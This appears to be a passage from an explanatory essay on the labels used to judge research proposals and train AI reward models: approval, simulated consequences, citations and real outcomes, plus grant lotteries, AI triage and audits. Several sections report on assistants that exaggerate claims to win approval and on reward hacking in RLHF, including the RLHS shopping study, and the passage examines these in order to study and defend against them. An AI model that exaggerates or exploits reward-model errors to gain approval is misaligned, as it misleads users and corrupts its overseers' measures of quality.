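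Within each group, the first scores hardly predicted the later ones. For the overall score, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas (95% confidence interval about −0.48 to 0.32) and 0.16 among experts' ideas (about −0.32 to 0.57). These intervals are so wide that the true correlations could be as high as those in grant research, or higher. Noise in both sets of reviews also pulls the correlations towards zero.

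The final measure was still a review. The effectiveness score comes closest to an outcome, because reviewers could see whether the method beat its competitors, but nobody tested whether other researchers could reproduce or use the findings. The ideas also covered one narrow kind of research and came from a 2024 model, so the gap may differ for current models.

This kind of follow-up is expensive. The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 for an average project. Reviews at $50 each added about $210, and computing was an additional cost.

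### Feedback after simulated consequences

Simulating the consequences costs much less. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this mainly with a shopping assistant. The assistant can see the features of three products. The user needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant about it. Training works as follows:

1. The user talks to the assistant and decides which product to buy, if any.
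2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product turns out to have the feature.
3. An evaluator compares two such interactions, including their simulated consequences, and picks the better one.
4. Developers train the assistant on these choices.

Ordinary RLHF skips the second step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can make that guess more optimistic by exaggerating. If the assistant's claims aren't an input to the simulator, exaggeration can still change what the user buys but not how well the product works.

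During training, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the user and the evaluator and usually ran the simulation. The researchers measured how much the user really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for an assistant based on Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

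| Evaluator's feedback | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After training on immediate feedback, the assistant left almost everyone satisfied, but users would have done better to buy nothing.

The researchers then tested two assistants based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios. Right after deciding, people gave almost the same ratings to the assistant trained on immediate feedback (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69), so these ratings did not show that the first was harmful and the second helpful. After buyers learned whether their product had the feature, the average rating was 2.65 for the first assistant and 3.71 for the second. Real benefit averaged −0.16 with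 the first and 0.43 with the second. The rate of regret, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

The researchers had assigned the requirements, and nobody spent their own money. The study also used only ten scenarios, so the very small p-values, which assume independent participants, probably overstate the certainty.

Feedback also depends on how far ahead the simulation looks. Suppose the benefit in each period lies between r_min and r_max, and each period counts γ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N periods changes the estimated difference in benefit between two assistants by at most

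$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

If the monthly benefit is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the total gain is at most 10. Stopping after 12 months could change the difference by up to 2.5, and stopping after 36 months by up to 0.2. Simulating only the first month would be nearly useless for damp that appears after two winters.

This result assumes that the simulated outcomes are accurate. In the shop, they are easy to simulate accurately because the outcome depends on whether a listed feature matches a stated need. For an insulation plan, the simulator would have to predict how moisture moves through a wall. If it ignored moisture, a plan that traps damp would look as good as a sound one, and everyone who judged the simulated results would make the same mistake. Strong optimisation could also favour plans that work only in the simulation. Developers should therefore carry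 out a random sample of plans and compare the real results with the simulated ones before training on the simulated results.

### Training on citations

For published research, citations already provide a rough measure of consequences, with the faults described earlier. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train an AI judge, then used the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas.

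The team started with 2.1 million preprints and paired papers from the same subfield with similar publication dates, so that their citation counts would be comparable. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they excluded pairs with 100 and 75 citations because the difference is only 25%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

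The judge reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The judge makes several attempts at each pair, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely.

The main test used pairs with larger gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. The judge had to choose correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the best judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model without this training. On papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, the best judge's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. For the two main judges, gains of 8 to 12 percentage points remained when both papers were linked to the same researcher or covered very similar topics,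 so the judges had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

The judge also improved at predicting which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores (from 76.8% to 88.5%). This supports the earlier suggestion that citations are partly a later form of approval. But the test compared only submissions with very high and very low scores, where real differences in quality should also be easiest to see.

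To train the second model, Tong and colleagues gave it a paper and had it propose several follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of its own comparisons that it won. With eight ideas, for example, one that beat six of the other seven would receive a reward of 0.86.

Three other language models then compared ideas from before and after training, and their majority preferred the trained model's idea for 81.5% of papers. When the model was trained against a judge that had never learned from citations, the figure was 73.0%. Citation labels therefore added 8.5 percentage points, and most of the improvement over an even 50% didn't depend on them. For papers published later, the labels added 12.5 points.

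Nobody carried out the ideas. Si and colleagues found that scores fell after researchers carried ideas out, so a preference among AI judges is weak evidence that the research would succeed.

The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results, but it scored new ideas, which have none. The second model also writes a title and abstract, so it could win comparisons by promising impressive findings. The training data leave out projects that failed before anyone wrote a paper, so the judge had little chance to learn what makes an idea fail.

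### Following rejected papers

Rejected conference papers are often published elsewhere, whereas a rejected grant project may never be carried out. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,365 of 10,253 rejected machine learning papers to versions published later.

Their model first learned to write reviews and ratings like those of human reviewers. In a second stage, it learned to predict citations instead. If a paper has c citations, its target rating is c/5, up to a maximum of 10, and a rating of r earns

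$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r-\text{target}|$$

plus 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 6 earns 6.4. A paper with 200 citations has a target of 10, so a rating of 8 earns 10.4 with the bonus. Unlike the matched pairs, this reward doesn't adjust for differences between subfields, so it can favour papers on crowded topics.

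Among the 1,000 most-cited rejected papers, the final model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.681 for the first-stage model's ratings and 0.492 for the human reviewers'. Among all 2,365 papers, the final model's correlation was 0.612.

These figures need caution because some of the published results are inconsistent. Human reviewers' average ratings barely varied with citations (5.32 for the most-cited tenth of the 1,000 papers and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth), which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.492. For the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, the paper gives the final model's correlation as 0.776 in one place and 0.427 in another.

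Rasool and colleagues also report that the model rated 10.2% of the highly cited rejected papers 7 or higher, while human reviewers rated 1.8% that high. But the model gave higher ratings overall, averaging 6.08 on the 1,000 papers against the reviewers' 5.11, so more papers would pass a fixed cutoff even if its judgment were no better. Comparing rankings avoids this problem. The model's top 40% of papers had a share of all later citations about 13.6 percentage points larger than the reviewers' top 40%.

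The study covers more rejected work than grant research usually can, but more than three quarters of the rejected papers have no matched publication. Authors may also have improved their papers after rejection, so the citations may reflect a better version than the one the reviewers saw.

### Comparing the labels

| Label | Delay | Cost | Main sources of error | Covers rejected work? | How an AI could game it |
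|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on sight | Minutes | Low | Disagreement and shared bias | Yes | Persuasive presentation |
| Judgment after simulated consequences | Minutes | Low once the simulator works | Mistakes in the simulation | Yes | Advice that works only in the simulation |
| Expert review after execution | Months | About $2,900 per project for Si and colleagues | Reviewers' biases, uneven execution | Only if someone carries it out | An impressive write-up |
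| Citations | Years | Low for existing papers | Fashion and luck | Only if someone publishes it | Popular topics and exaggerated findings |
| Direct measurement, such as damp in a wall | One winter or more | High | Weather and workmanship | Only if someone carries it out | Dry walls at the expense of cost or warmth |

Delay is also a problem because the assistant may have changed by the time the damp readings arrive, in which case the readings will apply to plans it no longer writes. Developers can collect approval labels as the assistant changes, but those labels may be biased. They can use both, with a small number of outcomes to correct a large number of approvals.

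### A worked example of combining approval and outcomes

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an assistant's insulation plans keep the walls dry. Evaluators approve or reject 10,200 plans. The developer then picks 200 of them at random, whatever the evaluators decided, and has builders carry them out.

| | Dry | Damp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Rejected | 8 | 32 | 40 |
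| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Evaluators approved 80% of these plans, but only 60% worked, so approval overstates success by 20 percentage points. Evaluators approved 76% of the other 10,000 plans, so the random sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of approved plans. The 60% figure is therefore probably a little too high as an estimate of the success rate for all plans.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for such corrections. For an average, the estimate is

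$$\hat\theta = \bar Z_{200} + \lambda\left(\bar g_{10{,}000}-\bar g_{200}\right)$$

where Z is 1 if the walls stay dry, g is 1 if the evaluator approves, and the bars are averages. The weight λ controls how much the approvals count. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if approval itself is biased, because both averages of g contain the same bias and it cancels.

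A good λ here is the success rate of approved plans minus that of rejected plans, or 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.5. The estimate is then 0.60 + 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.80) = 0.58. Weighting each group's success rate by its share of the 10,000 plans gives the same answer: 0.76 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.58.

Adding the 10,000 approvals to the 200 outcomes reduces the standard error only slightly, from 3.5 percentage points to 3.2, about as much as 40 more outcomes would. With λ = 1, there would be no gain in precision. If approval and outcome have a correlation of ρ, a very large number of approvals makes n outcomes as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) outcomes alone. Here ρ is 0.41, so 200 outcomes count as 240. They would count as about 400 if ρ were 0.71, and as only 207 if it were 0.19, the illustrative correlation between NIH scores and later citations.

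With few outcomes, adding approvals can make the estimate worse, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 outcomes and 0.07 with 200. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of outcomes in advance, and warns that treating predicted labels as real ones leads to planned samples that are too small.

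The method also depends on how the developer chose the plans to follow up. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that such corrections require a known probability of selection for each item. If builders had carried out only approved plans, the developer would know that 70% of those worked but not how many of the rejected plans would have. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 53%, if every rejected plan would fail, to 77%, if every one would work. The developer could estimate the overall rate by following up 2% of approved plans and 1% of rejected ones, as long as each rejected plan counts twice in the analysis.

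The developer can also use the same 200 outcomes to find which features evaluators overrate. Suppose half of the plans have a tidy layout. Evaluators approve 90 of the 100 tidy plans and 70 of the 100 untidy ones, but only 60 plans in each group work. Approval therefore overstates success by 30 percentage points for tidy plans and by 10 for untidy ones. This 20-point difference has a standard error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be chance, but a 5-point difference would be too small to detect with this sample. The developer could subtract 20 points from the predicted approval of tidy plans to make them comparable with untidy ones. Training the assistant on the corrected scores will change its plans, so the developer will then need new outcomes to re-estimate the correction.

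Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use a similar correction while training the reward model itself. They show that removing all of the cheap labels' bias isn't always best, because a correction based on few trusted labels adds noise of its own. Their method gives the correction a weight a, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the bias in each training step. With a very large number of cheap labels, the best weight is

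$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of trusted labels in the step, and S is the variance that the cheap labels can't explain. If B is 0.2 and S is 1, the best weight is 0.5 with 25 trusted labels and 0.8 with 100.

In one experiment, only 5% of the comparisons kept their human labels, and weaker reward models labeled the rest. The table shows how often the resulting reward model matched people's choices on new pairs.

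| Cheap labels' agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Full correction | Adjustable correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (random) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without correction did worse than ignoring the cheap labels in two of these three cases. The adjustable correction did best in all three, and it gained 5 percentage points even in the last row, where the cheap labels were random. Random labels contain no information about what people prefer, so that gain must come from something else in the method, which may also account for part of the gains in the other rows.

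The trusted labels in this experiment were human choices, so the accuracies measure how well the models predict approval. Frankel and colleagues did not test the method on advice or plans using measured outcomes as the trusted labels.

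## Deciding what predicted approval may be used for

A funder or developer who can predict approval might use the prediction to reject clearly weak items, to rank strong ones, or as a training target. Each use needs different evidence.

Using predicted approval scores to reject weak items doesn't require the scores to distinguish between the items that pass. It does require knowing how many good items the cutoff would reject. To estimate that number, a sample of low-scoring items has to go ahead so that their results can be checked.

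Scores can be used to rank strong items only if they predict results within the strong group. A correlation across the full range doesn't show that they do, because it may come mostly from the weak items. Among NIH grants in the top fifth, for example, scores barely predicted citations.

Using predicted approval as a training reward requires more evidence than any other use. Training acts on every difference in reward, including differences too small to trust in a ranking, and it leads the assistant to write answers unlike any that evaluators have judged. Developers therefore need to show that the quality of answers keeps rising as they optimise more strongly for predicted approval.

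Thelwall and colleagues similarly consider AI scores of grant applications too weak to replace experts on final panels. They think the scores might stand in for one reviewer, help funders find the weakest proposals for quick rejection, or help check human reviewers for bias.

### When to treat two scores as a tie

Suppose the mean scores of two applications differ by d standard deviations, measured across all applications in the competition, and that mean scores have a reliability of R. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that a very large panel of similar reviewers would rank the two the same way is

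$$P = \Phi\left(d\sqrt{\frac{R}{2(1-R)}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With R = 0.5, half of any gap is likely to be noise, so a gap of one standard deviation shrinks to an expected 0.5. The uncertainty around that 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.71. Dividing 0.5 by 0.71 gives 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 76%.

| Gap between mean scores | R = 0.2 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 |
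|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 57% | 64% | 73% |
| 1 standard deviation | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| 2 standard deviations | 76% | 92% | 99% |
| Gap needed for 80% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

These percentages measure consensus, not quality, because even a very large panel would keep any bias its members share. If quality makes up half of the shared variance, as in the earlier example, an application that leads another by one standard deviation at R = 0.5 is better only 66% of the time, or 56% if quality makes up a tenth.

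A funder can decide how sure it wants to be that two applications are ranked correctly, and treat them as tied if the gap between their scores is too small for that. In the first EPSRC call described earlier, average scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 on a six-point scale, and three reviewers per application would give a reliability of about 0.5. A funder that wanted 80% certainty would then need a gap of about one point, and would treat applications averaging 4.4 and 4.9 as tied.

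Pairwise ties don't sort applications into separate groups, because by the same rule 4.0 ties with 4.7 and 4.7 ties with 5.4, but 4.0 and 5.4 are distinct. Comparing each application with the funding line is simpler. Suppose a funder has 100 applications, 20 grants and a reliability of 0.5. Only the two best-scoring applications have at least an 80% chance of being in a very large panel's top 20, and about 64 have a chance of less than 20%. That leaves 18 grants for the other 34 applications, whose scores don't settle whether they belong in the top 20.

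### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a funder accepts the clearly strong applications, rejects the clearly weak ones and draws lots among the rest. Each of the 34 applications in the example would have a 53% chance of funding. Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers could save time by identifying only the top 20% of applications. NIH would then choose among these at random or according to its priorities.

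Small differences in scores can also have lasting effects. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a 2018 study of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose nearly identical review scores fell just above or below the funding threshold. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. Research achievements enabled by the first grant did not explain the gap. A lottery wouldn't remove the winners' advantage, but it would give applicants with near-equal scores the same chance of getting it.

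The Health Research Council of New Zealand was an early adopter of lotteries, which it used for its Explorer Grants. The Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation have also drawn lots. The Swiss method resembles the example above. Statisticians estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and the funder can draw lots among proposals whose range includes the funding line.

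Most measured results on grant lotteries concern how applicants respond to them. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed Explorer Grant applicants and found that 63% accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. Only 126 people answered, and support was higher among those who had won. These answers can't show whether a lottery leads to better or worse research.

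A lottery does lower the average quality of what gets funded, because even weak scores contain some information, but the loss is smaller when scores are less predictive. In the example with 100 applications, if quality makes up half of the shared variance, funding strictly by score would raise average quality 0.70 standard deviations above that of all applicants, and the partial lottery would raise it by 0.55. If scores correlate with results at only 0.19, the illustrative figure for NIH, the gains are 0.27 and 0.21.

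The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, considered a lottery for its biomedical programme and decided against it. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. About 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, so a draw straight after the first screening could fund poor projects. The foundation also rejects a draw after peer review because its interviews with shortlisted applicants change the ranking considerably, moving projects by an average of 3.8 places out of 12 in the 2020 round. But this doesn't show that the interviews improved the ranking, since a second noisy judgment would also change it.

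Funders can also look for more evidence about close cases. La Caixa's *Healthcare research 2026 call eligibility evaluation guidelines* provide for a fourth reviewer for some proposals that might make the shortlist. If three reviewers give a reliability of 0.50, a fourth raises it to only 0.57. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that AI scores could break ties. This might add a little information, but unlike a lottery, an AI system would apply the same preferences to every close case, and applicants could learn to write for them.

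### Ties and uncertainty in reward models

AI labelers face close calls too. If they have to choose between two equally sound answers, they may pick the tidier one, and the reward model will learn to reward tidiness. Developers can let them answer "about the same" instead. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, but the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended it in 1967:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad P(B \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{(r_A-r_B)}}$$

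The remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ = 1 there are no ties, and a larger θ makes them more common. With θ = 2 and equal scores, the three possible labels are equally likely. If A scores 1 point higher, 58% of evaluators should prefer A and 27% should call it a tie. Training on a tie label pulls the two scores together, and discarding the pair would lose that information.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, using a method that trains an assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Treating tied pairs as clear preferences made translation and summarisation worse, but adding the same pairs as ties, with a suitable formula, avoided the decline.

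*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models partly on ties, which are questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with only small gaps among the correct answers. If those gaps were large, training would reward an AI for favouring one correct answer over another, for no benefit.

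Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models on the same preferences, and reduce the reward when the models disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that using several models reduced reward hacking, where an assistant exploits a reward model's errors, but didn't eliminate it because the models often made the same errors. Disagreement can reveal mistakes that only some of the models make, but not a bias they all learned from the labels.

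More recent work limits optimisation itself. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the highest-scoring of N answers can lead to worse answers when N is too large, and presents a more cautious selection method that avoids this. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw reward with the Bradley–Terry probability that evaluators would prefer an answer to a reference answer. Raising the score from 3 to 5 points above the reference then adds only 0.04 to the reward, so the assistant gains little from pursuing extreme scores. Training stayed stable for longer, and an AI judge rated the resulting assistants above those trained with competing methods, which shows that they won more approval but does not show that they produced better outcomes.

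Developers can apply the tie rule when they select answers. A gap of 1.1 in Bradley–Terry scores means that 75% of evaluators would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a developer might treat smaller gaps as ties. Drawing lots among tied answers has a drawback here too. Picking at random from the top 4 of 16 answers, instead of taking the highest-scoring one, cuts the expected gain in approval from 1.77 standard deviations to 1.20, and any gain in quality falls in proportion. It is better to check tied answers in another way, such as asking a builder to look at the four highest-scoring insulation plans.

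### AI triage with human checks

La Caixa already uses AI to reject weak proposals. Three language models learn from the texts and review scores of past proposals, and each model sorts new ones into a bottom, middle or top class. If all three put a proposal in the bottom class, two experienced reviewers read it. The proposal goes to full peer review if either reviewer has a reasonable doubt about removing it.

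The table combines figures from Carbonell Cortés and colleagues with 2025 figures from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes a *Nature* news article.

| Year | Proposals | Flagged by AI | Rescued by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (test only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2022, all the proposals still went through normal review, so the foundation could see which funded proposals the system would have removed. One of the 86 proposals marked for removal won funding. At a success rate of about 5%, a random 86 would have included about four winners, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance. The interview stage gives better evidence. About 80 of the 546 proposals reached interviews, so a random 116 would have included about 17 of them, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention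 only one flagged proposal that reached that stage.

The system therefore predicts fairly well which proposals la Caixa's reviewers will reject. The test could not show whether those projects would have produced poor research.

Both human checkers had agreed to remove the flagged proposal that later won funding. It differed from the projects that usually succeed in the programme, and some reviewers thought its impact was too local. The checkers also rejected one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had included for comparison, and it also won funding. A quick human check can therefore miss good projects with or without an AI recommendation.

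Some checkers worried that seeing the flag would bias them. The foundation replied that hiding it would force them to do a full review. It encourages them to overrule the AI when in doubt, because sending a weak proposal to peer review is a much smaller mistake than losing a good one. In 2025 the checkers sent 38% of flagged proposals to peer review anyway, so they were not simply approving the AI's recommendations. The system still spared peer reviewers 11% of the proposals, which matters to a foundation that struggles to find good reviewers.

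The foundation also retrains the models every year and expects to use earlier removals as examples of weak proposals, although those proposals never received full reviews. The models could therefore learn to repeat mistaken removals. Requiring all three models to agree gives limited protection, because they learn from the same past scores and two of them share a base model.

### A cull without human readers

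In June 2026, CRANE, a UK network of cybersecurity researchers, invited proposals for pilot projects worth up to £50,000 each. CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in the initial assessment, but that human reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would decide the final ranking. On September 25, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them. After criticism from academics, CRANE agreed to repeat the review for all applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

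The call document warned applicants about AI, but its promises about reviewers and the panel could reasonably have led them to expect that a person would see every proposal.

Rejecting half is also much riskier than rejecting a few. Suppose an AI's scores correlate at 0.4 with the average score from a very large panel, which is roughly the earlier estimate for Gemma 3 27B. A funder that used these scores to reject the bottom tenth of proposals would lose under 2% of the proposals the panel would put in its top tenth, but it would lose more than a fifth of them if it rejected the bottom half. CRANE's tool may have been more accurate or less accurate than this, but any imperfect tool will lose more good proposals as the cutoff rises.

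### Rules at other funders

Many funders are looking for ways to reduce the load on reviewers. Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC and ESRC, have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved. Together, those changes would cut the success rate by almost three quarters.

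In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to its grant assessment, starting in October. It aims to at least halve processing times by 2031. Its staff will test rejecting some applications before peer review, and more calls will have applicants review one another's proposals. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reports that a pilot of such review cut decision times by 53% to 65%. UKRI will also put more limits on applications to popular calls. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that such limits can shift selection to universities, which may have less experience with it.

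UKRI is more cautious about AI. It will begin with a retrospective trial that compares an AI's assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. The trial puts nobody's funding at risk, but it tests only whether the AI predicts approval. UKRI could learn more by also comparing the AI's scores with the results of funded projects, although restriction of range would still complicate that comparison.

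The European Research Council (ERC) forbids its reviewers to delegate evaluation to AI. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026) bars them from using AI, even a model on their own computer, to judge a proposal's merit, draft a review, check a finished review for missing points, or summarise a proposal so they can avoid reading it. The ERC's reasons are that understanding and judging a proposal are human responsibilities, and that sending one to an outside service breaches confidentiality. Reviewers may still use AI to polish their language or look up background on a topic.

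The ban also helps keep reviewers' scores independent. If reviewers relied on the same AI, their scores could agree more closely while sharing its mistakes. But the ERC also gives up help that some funders might find useful, such as a second check for flaws a reviewer missed. The Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends AI for screening and sorting applications, but not for peer review or final decisions.

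Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist who has called for changes to grant evaluation, warns that if AI agents both write and review proposals, the system would come to measure how well agents simulate "what funders have previously rewarded" (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*). Training an assistant against a reward model similarly rewards it for simulating what evaluators have previously approved.

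### An audit routine

A funder or developer who relies on predicted approval needs to keep checking it. The following routine works for both.

1. **Re-score a random sample.** Have new evaluators score items independently, without seeing the earlier scores. Recalculate the reliability and the spread of scores, then update the gap that counts as a tie. With two new scores for each of 100 items, an ICC of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.09, so a small audit will detect only large changes.

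2. **Follow some low-scored items to their outcomes.** Choose them at random from everything the score would reject, and record each item's chance of selection. A funder can send some flagged proposals to full review, but it has to fund a few of them to learn how the research turns out. A developer can have people try some of the answers that the reward model rejected. If none of 60 such items turns out well, the true share of good items is probably below 5%.

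3. **Repeat the controlled edits.** Keep some edits the same each time so that results are comparable, and add new ones for tricks that applicants or the assistant have learned since the last audit. Include edits that damage the substance as well as edits to presentation.

4. **Recheck after each round of training.** Collect fresh answers from the new assistant, and keep the audit items out of the training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeatedly retrained a reward model on new answers and then the assistant on the new rewards. The reward model's errors did less harm in later rounds, but the gains also shrank, and an assistant that had gone wrong early often failed to recover. The preferences were simulated, so the pattern may differ with people.

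Whoever runs the audit should decide beforehand which results would lead them to restrict the score's use. A funder might return to full peer review if, among the flagged proposals it follows up, more than 5% turn out well. A developer might go back to an earlier version of the assistant if measured quality falls while predicted approval rises.
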